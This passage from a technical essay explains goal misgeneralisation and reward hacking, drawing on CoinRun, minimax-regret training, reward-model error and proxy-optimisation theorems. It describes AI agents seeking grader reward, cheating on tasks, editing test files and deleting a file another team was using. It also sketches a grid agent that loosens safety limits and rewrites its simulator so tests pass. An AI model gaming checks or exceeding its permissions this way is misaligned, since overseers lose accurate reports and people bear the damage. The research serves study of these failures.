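When one customer in a thousand has moved, Z is 30 times closer to U than U′ is, and a robot that pursues Z does better under U than one that pursues U′. When half of them have moved, U′ is closer to U, and the robot that pursues U′ does better. The 2δ bound holds for U′ on any mix of trips because U and U′ are close in every situation, but U and Z can differ by 1, so a good result for Z on one mix of trips puts no useful limit on its regret on another.

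More testing can help here, though it could not separate Robots 1 and 2 by their scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million trips are enough to measure a score to within 0.001. An evaluator who examines each failure needs far fewer, since 3,000 trips have a 95% chance of including at least one customer who has moved. But no number of trips is enough if the test includes only customers who still live at the address on the label.

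### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A robot that has to deliver a parcel to a customer who has moved can fail by getting lost, or by driving smoothly to the old address and handing the parcel to a stranger. Both failures score 0 under U.

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes treating robustness as two quantities, how well a system's capabilities carry over to new situations and how well its goal does. On this view, robust capabilities are good only if the goal is equally robust. For some systems, we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Mikulik's example of the danger is a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down.

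Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either quantity. A commenter suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do as well on that reward function. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the count could depend on which one is inferred.

The name for the second kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as what happens when an agent earns a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write this as two conditions on a policy π, the intended reward R and some other reward R′:

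- In the training environments, π behaves roughly like a policy that is optimal for R and also like one that is optimal for R′.
- In the new environments, π still behaves like a policy that is optimal for R′, but no longer like one that is optimal for R.

It is hard to show that the agent still acts capably, because an evaluator who can choose R′ after seeing the behaviour can always find one that fits. Langosco and colleagues deal with this much as MacDermott and colleagues later did with MEG, by checking whether goals help to predict what the agent does. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of fixed policies that have no goal. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to where the goal square had been during training. The probability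 was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random anywhere else.

Each goal in that mixture was simple, rewarding only a single square, and this restriction excludes functions that merely copy the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues concede that good priors over goals are hard to define for larger environments and that the calculation soon becomes intractable there.

### The CoinRun experiment

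The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In the normal game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents on these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

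The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward, so the weighted distance between them is zero.

Incompetence is a poor explanation for missing the coin, because an agent has to dodge the same dangers to reach the end of a test level as it did in training. Langosco and colleagues also counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which it missed the coin and reached the end. Their conference slides show what a loss of capability can look like in the same game when the contrast of the agent's picture is changed.

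A score on levels with moved coins would have been misleading by itself, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent collected the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it on 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it run past coins and then jump endlessly against the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had some influence on its behavior.

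Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place on a small share of the levels. Doing this on just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

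Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. An imperfect proxy can therefore survive training that sometimes penalises it.

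### Which wrong goal?

"Go to the end" is itself ambiguous, since an agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going.

The agent's network also contained a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. So the policy headed right while the critic gave high values to the wall, and neither tracked the coin. On the training levels, the goals of heading right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all agree.

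In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in their training made shape matter more than colour, so this was a failure only relative to what the designers had in mind.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information afterwards. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with pictures from 50 test levels, without using any rewards from the test levels. It produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical picture for each and pick the right one. An agent trained on the chosen function collected 71.70% of the coins, while one that maximised the average of the two functions, with no help from a person, collected 65.42%. ACE is proprietary,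 so the result is hard to build on, but it shows how little information was missing, since a choice between two functions is a single bit.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

Langosco and colleagues did not try shares between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied much smaller ones, and asked whether training could find the rare informative levels by itself. They classify levels by comparing a true goal with a proxy:

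- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C under the true goal.

On non-distinguishing levels, training does not select against an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly, even though the two goals may differ there. For example, if the only path to a corner runs over the cheese, and the run continues after the agent reaches the cheese, an agent heading for the corner also reaches the cheese as fast as possible.

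Training usually stops at a policy that is good but not perfect. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that training accepts any policy with an average regret of at most ε. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and has a regret of more than βC in deployment:

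1. Take a policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level. On the C-distinguishing levels, choose one that loses more than C under the true goal.
2. On non-distinguishing levels this policy is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
3. On the others it loses at most 1, so its average regret in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

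For example, if 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing and C is 0.9, the policy's regret in training is at most 0.001. If every deployment level is distinguishing, its regret there is more than 0.9. The theorem shows that such a policy would pass, but it doesn't show that training will produce one, because it doesn't model which policies the learning method tends to produce.

### Why maximising regret finds the rare cases

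An adversary can choose the mix of training levels to maximize the agent's regret, instead of the mix being fixed. The agent then looks for the policy with the smallest regret against this adversary, a criterion called minimax expected regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible by this criterion has regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

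The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some single policy is therefore optimal on every level, so it has zero regret against any adversary. A policy within ε of this optimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels.

The adversary does not need to know what the proxy is. A competent robot that pursues Z has zero regret on ordinary trips, because the best policy for U would do the same, but its regret is 1 whenever the customer has moved. An adversary that looks for high regret will pick customers who have moved, which raises these trips from 0.1% of the training to all of it. Once the robot learns to find the new address, its regret on these trips disappears and the adversary looks for other trips with high regret.

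Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would be less reliable. If a wall closes off the cheese completely, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that picks low-scoring levels could fill the training with unsolvable mazes. Regret in such a maze is also zero, because no policy could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest score on the worst level can leave goal misgeneralisation in place when the best possible score on some levels is low. But regret is also high where the agent only lacks skill, so an adversary that maximises regret may use part of the training on levels that are difficult but don't reveal the agent's goal.

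Minimax regret judges performance by the worst situation instead of an average over situations, so rare differences no longer go undetected. It does not help detect small differences that are present in every situation. Robot 1's regret is 0.04 on every trip, so with a tolerance of 0.05 it passes whatever mix of trips the adversary picks.

### What happened in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and trained agents with the share of distinguishing levels ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels. The first training method they tested was domain randomisation, the standard practice of drawing levels from a fixed distribution. They scored all the agents on 256 levels, almost all of them distinguishing.

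| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels needed with a fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and still scored highly under the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they were capable but did not pursue the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, the training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted most of its effort. The thresholds also show that the 2% figure from CoinRun does not generalize. Training for much longer slightly lowered the share needed in Cheese on a Dish.

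They compared this with two methods that try to maximise regret. The simpler one is a form of prioritised level replay. The adversary draws levels from the same distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and makes the agent practise on them. The other method, ACCEL, also randomly changes the levels it has kept and tests the changed versions. For most experiments, the researchers allowed only changes that could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

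Both methods estimate regret, which depends on the best possible score on each level. The practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. To test the effect of a better estimate, the researchers also ran a version that computes the best possible score exactly with a graph algorithm.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while training on the fixed distribution required 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts.

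Each practical method's agents misgeneralised when distinguishing levels made up too small a share of the original distribution, because the adversary had little or nothing to amplify. The theorem has no such threshold because it assumes an adversary that can immediately choose any level. ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could create them.

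The other failure came from the estimate of regret. Test levels in Keys and Chests have so few chests that agents rarely score high by chance. If an agent has never done well on a level, the practical estimate of its regret there is low, even if it could do much better. An agent that has never pursued the true goal on a level therefore provides no evidence of how much it is missing, and such levels are where that evidence would be most useful for the adversary's training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than both the fixed distribution and the simpler adversary.

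The guarantee also requires that the designers can generate the situations in question and that the reward is right in them, neither of which the algorithm ensures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers often get rewards wrong in rare cases. If the designers of the delivery robot never thought about customers who have moved, they may well have rewarded delivery to the old address, and maximising regret would then train the robot to pursue Z.

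### When nothing in training separates the goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider training with no distinguishing cases at all. Their main subject is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, but they first prove a more general lemma. It has three premises about the training utility U and a rival Ũ:

- Training is ambiguous. Under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for Ũ.
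- The rival diverges substantially. Under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly under U.
- The training strategy is indifferent. It may produce any agent that is optimal for U under all the training distributions.

These premises imply that training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises. An agent that follows an optimal policy for Ũ under every distribution is, by the first premise, also optimal for U throughout training, so by the third premise, training may produce it. The distribution where U and Ũ diverge can't be one of the training distributions, because the optimal policies coincide on those. The agent therefore hasn't seen this distribution before, and it pursues Ũ there with full competence while doing very badly under U.

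The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which is the reason for the word "may". The lemma gives no probability. Real training methods are not indifferent between goals. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to go right in run after run. The lemma would not apply to a method that favoured the intended goal, but we would need some reason other than the training scores to believe that a method did so. The first premise is strict, since it fails if the optimal policies differ on even a single training distribution. The theorem about small shares of distinguishing levels covers that case, because it allows for imperfect training.

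Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose that every label in the training data is right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer instead makes mistakes during training, in a way that the model can learn, every agent that is fully capable under the training utility predicts what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct.

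### Agents that pursue the grader's score

The same ambiguity arises with language models trained by reinforcement learning, which may aim to do a task or to satisfy whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. While the grader gives high marks only for good work, both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same score, because the best way to earn high marks is to do the task. The goals can lead to different behaviour once the grader has a flaw that the model can exploit, such as a test file that it can edit. To separate the goals deliberately, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents implying that graders reward one coding style and the developer prefers another, and a second copy on documents implying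 the reverse. During a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, successive versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the developer's.

Cheating is easier to measure than the goal behind it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rates included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate is good for users, but it does not show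 that a model pursues the task. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can behave well without cheating, and that a model can also cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

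## When optimising a nearby utility function does serious harm

By the 2δ bound, an agent that optimises a function close to the intended one loses little. Yet there are many cases where an agent did very well on its reward and badly at the job. In one, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This is reward hacking, in which optimising a proxy leads to a poor score under the true function. (In goal misgeneralisation the training reward can be right and the agent learns something else. Here the reward itself is wrong.)

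The bound requires the two functions to be close on every outcome. Proxies are usually close to the true function only on average, or only for familiar behaviour, so these cases don't contradict the bound.

### One flaw in 10,000 outcomes

Suppose a delivery can end in 10,000 ways, with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The designers can't observe the true utility, so they use a proxy that scores each delivery from a photograph the robot takes. The proxy equals the true utility for every outcome except one, in which the robot delivers nothing and photographs a picture of a parcel on a doorstep. That outcome has a true utility of 0 and a proxy value of 1.1.

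The average gap between the two functions over all outcomes is 0.00011, and their correlation is 0.999. But the largest gap is 1.1, so the 2δ bound shows only that regret is at most 2.2, which is more than the range of the true utility. A robot that maximises the proxy fakes the photograph on every trip and gets a true utility of 0.

A weaker optimiser does much better. Suppose the robot considers n outcomes drawn at random and brings about the one with the highest proxy value:

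| Outcomes considered | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

Up to about 100 draws, better optimisation improves both scores. Beyond that, the robot finds the flaw more and more often, and the true score collapses while the proxy score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

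### Proxies that cannot mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy reward function is safe to optimise. It defines two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. If no change does this, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower the true score.

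In the paper's example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

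If the robot can also choose at random, the second proxy fails too. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every time and the attic half the time. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers its true score from 1.5 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

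The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies:

1. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither function makes all policies tie. Among the policies that are best under R₁, take the one that scores highest under R₂. It must also be best under R₂, since any policy that beat it there would be worse under R₁. So one policy is best under both functions, and by the same argument one is worst under both.
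2. Follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both scores rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Any policy π therefore ties with one of these mixtures under R₁, at λ = α, and with one under R₂, at λ = β.
4. If α is less than β, the mixture halfway between them beats π under R₁ and loses to it under R₂, which makes the pair hackable. The same happens with the roles swapped if α is greater. So α equals β.
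5. Every policy then has the same position on both scales, and the two functions rank all policies identically.

For agents that can't randomise at the start, the result follows from the geometry behind the STARC distances, in which a reward function is a direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in visit counts increases one reward and decreases the other. This is true even among policies within ε of the best proxy score, so ignoring incompetent policies doesn't prevent this.

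By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the original and doesn't make all the policies tie. The proof gradually changes the reward function towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its ranking reverses, so the change can stop at a tie before any ranking has reversed. When there are finitely many states and actions, the set of all policies that never randomise is also finite, so such a proxy always exists for it. But a learning system usually passes through random policies during training, and these are outside that set.

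Hackability also doesn't measure harm. The delivery robot's U and U′ are hackable, although a change of policy that improves one can lower the other by at most about 5% of its range. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some ε, which would bring the definition closer to the STARC distances.

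### Low error and high regret

Many proxies are learned from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the designers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. The designers can estimate the reward model's average error on test data, but the 2δ bound depends on its largest error.

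*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed expected error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch.

Whether a small average error guarantees low regret depends on whether the data distribution or the error is fixed first. If the distribution is fixed first and its rarest outcome has probability p, an average error of ε allows no single error larger than ε/p, so the regret is at most 2ε/p. For example, with 10,000 equally likely outcomes, an average error below 0.0000005 guarantees a regret below 0.01. If the error is fixed first, one can choose a distribution where a disastrous outcome is so rare that a huge error there hardly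 affects the average. A test error of 0.0001 is therefore reassuring only if one also knows how rare the rarest reachable outcomes are in the data.

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties. A calculation with the most common one shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty is α times the KL divergence from the reference policy, in natural-log units. The best policy then gives outcome x a probability proportional to

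P_ref(x)·exp(V(x)/α),

where P_ref is the reference policy's distribution and V is the proxy. The rarity of an outcome counts against it only through a logarithm. An outcome that is 1,000 times rarer needs only about 7α more proxy value to be equally likely.

If the reference policy picks evenly among the 10,000 outcomes, a penalty with α = 0.1 works well. The robot fakes the photograph on 0.3% of trips, and its true score is 0.90. But if the fake's proxy value is 2.2 instead of 1.1, the robot fakes it on 99.4% of trips, although the average error rises only to 0.00022. With a million outcomes and still one flaw, a proxy value of 2.66 would have the same effect, with an average error below 0.000003. So for any fixed α, the regularised policy can be almost as bad as possible however small the average error is. With 10,000 outcomes, raising α to 1 would stop the faking, but the true score would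 be 0.58, little better than choosing at random.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) looked for this mismatch in language models. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the two models agreed on test comparisons and how much of the achievable improvement a policy trained on the proxy obtained.

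Agreement predicted performance only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several answers and 0.61 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Proxies with similar accuracy led to different results. The most informative test pairs also depended on the optimiser. For PPO, they were pairs whose preferred answer was among the best available, while for picking the best of several answers, pairs from the middle and bottom of the range were more useful. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimises more aggressively and so reaches answers with higher rewards. Their "true" reward was itself a reward model, so the experiment shows how errors spread from one model to another, but not how well either captures human preferences.

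### Closeness under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* argues that designers have some typical behaviour in mind and choose a reward that tracks their aims for that behaviour. It therefore defines a good proxy relative to a reference policy. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two functions can differ by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true score than the reference policy.

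The paper proves a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the reference policy π₀. Let P be the proxy, R the true reward, and σ_P and σ_R their standard deviations under π₀. If π visits only places that π₀ sometimes visits, then

[J_R(π) − J_R(π₀)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r)·{[J_P(π) − J_P(π₀)]/σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)}.

Scores here are discounted per-step averages, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of places that π and π₀ visit. It equals the ratio of π's visit frequency to π₀'s at each place, averaged over π's visits, minus one.

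For the robot that always fakes its photograph, r is 0.9993 and χ² is 9,999. The bound allows the true score to fall from the reference policy's 0.50 to 0.00, and it does, to two decimal places. For the robot that picks the best of 100 outcomes, χ² is only about 49. The bound guarantees a true score of at least 0.91, and the actual score is 0.98. Very high correlation can therefore lead to either a large improvement or total failure, depending on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

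One way to use the bound is to maximise the proxy score minus a penalty of σ_P·√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². This penalty differs from the usual RLHF penalty in two ways. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of probabilities, while KL divergence grows with its logarithm, so the chi-squared penalty is much harsher on behaviour the reference policy almost never shows. The penalty also applies to the states the agent reaches, not only to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost every penalty based only on actions fails, in general, to guarantee a lower bound on true improvement.

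The experiments covered five tasks. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true reward was minus the total commuting time and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Trained on the proxy alone, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway then moved quickly, and the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives median true rewards from five training runs, where higher is better:

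| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
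| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All five proxies were correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, yet optimising any of them without a penalty did worse than not optimising. The chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy every time, although for the pandemic it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward. Designers who don't have the true reward would have to guess the weight or estimate r. The chi-squared penalty did seem to work over a wider range of weights, which makes a poor guess less harmful.

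### Why the true score rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and optimising a proxy means moving through this solid in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch raises both. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

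The delivery robot example shows how optimising a proxy, U′, can first raise and then slightly lower the score under the true function, U. The possible policies form a triangle, with a corner for each of the three outcomes. At the centre, each outcome has a probability of one third and the score under U is 0.65. Moving from there in the direction of U′ makes failures rarer until there are none. At that point, 49.7% of trips end in a hand-over and 50.3% end with the parcel left at the door, and the score under U is 0.98. U′ then increases along the edge towards the corner where the robot leaves every parcel at the door, and the score under U falls to 0.96. The fall is only 0.02 because U and U′ are close on every outcome.

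To find out how often such falls occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and random transitions. In each they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing intensity. The true score rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure includes every fall, however small. The proxies were also random blends rather than attempts to describe a task, so the rate for designed rewards could be quite different.

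The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction lowers some reward function within θ of the proxy exactly when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. Equivalently, the step raises the proxy by less than sin θ times as much as a step of the same length straight along the proxy's direction would. The rule is to stop as soon as this condition holds.

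U and its proxy U′ are 2.5 degrees apart. A designer who knows this lets the robot continue while U′ increases at 4.4% or more of its initial rate. Along the edge of the triangle, U′ increases at 0.9% of that rate, so the robot stops at the corner of its path, where it scores 0.98 under U. But if U′ had been the true function, stopping there would have lost 0.005 with no benefit.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The rule guards against the worst function within the angle, even though most functions within it would have kept improving. If the designer's estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

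### Leaving something out

Designers often omit things they care about from the utility function because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that under certain conditions any such omission leads to unlimited harm. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy utility function rewards only some of the attributes.

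If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy of revenue plus quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. A feed that started with revenue and quality at 3 and the other two at 6 would fall from 18 to about 14.1.

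The loss stops there because the constraint uses squares, so pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The feed therefore doesn't meet the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which requires every reduction to free resources, although they present it as a case of that theorem.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which optimising a similar utility function does serious harm. The true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. An optimiser whose proxy counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty if beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty can fall to −100, it ends with 4.32 of happiness and a total of −95.68.

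The main theorem concerns this second possibility. Its condition, called compactness, is that for every level u, the affordable states with a true utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then, for any u and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below u, provided that attribute can fall far enough. The argument is short:

1. Among the affordable states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because the set is closed and bounded.
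2. In that state, lower the omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy score rises.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state with a utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. Since the optimiser approaches the highest proxy score available, it must end up below u too.

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because it places no condition on how low the attributes can actually go. If beauty cannot fall below 0, optimising the proxy improves a world that starts with 2 of each attribute, raising the total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, including any that runs from 0 to 1. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 gives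 a function that ranks the states exactly as x + y does. The same proxy still leads away from the best state, but the new function does not satisfy compactness.

As a replacement, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the earlier result about omitted features, this condition implies that fully optimising the proxy makes things worse. The condition depends only on how the states are ranked, so it applies to bounded utility functions. A world with 3 of each satisfies it, since 6 is more than 4.25, but a world with 2 of each does not.

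Actual Balance is almost the conclusion itself, since it assumes that the optimiser's end state is worse than the present. But it does help focus debate about a particular case on whether anything could compensate for losing the omitted feature entirely. Both arguments concern the end of the process and don't predict how soon the harm begins. Neth accepts that optimising a proxy may do good for a while.

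Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain under a suitable proxy is a true gain, or changing the proxy as circumstances change. The second process converges to the best state if the proxy always covers the attributes where improvement currently adds the most and the least utility for the resources used, and the rest stay fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its importance, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop when things get worse. This only requires judging whether life is improving, but even that can be hard when the harm is delayed or has other causes.

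### How precise an objective must be

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. It considers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. The designer fixes a proxy objective in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises that proxy.

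They define catastrophe as expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between the expected true rewards of two uninformed agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Like a robot controlled by a random neural network, it probably falls over and does no harm, and its expected true reward is V₀. The second is highly capable but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's. It may rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary, and its expected true reward, V̄, is much lower.

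An agent that manages an electricity grid can do more harm by competently optimising a nearby utility function than by acting at random. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to get a software change accepted. If it is highly capable and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is then at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

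The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and which results the agent can bring about is independent of how good they are. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must then contain at least

(1/p)·D(V†‖V̄ + σ/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the capable but uninformed agent obtains, and p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b.

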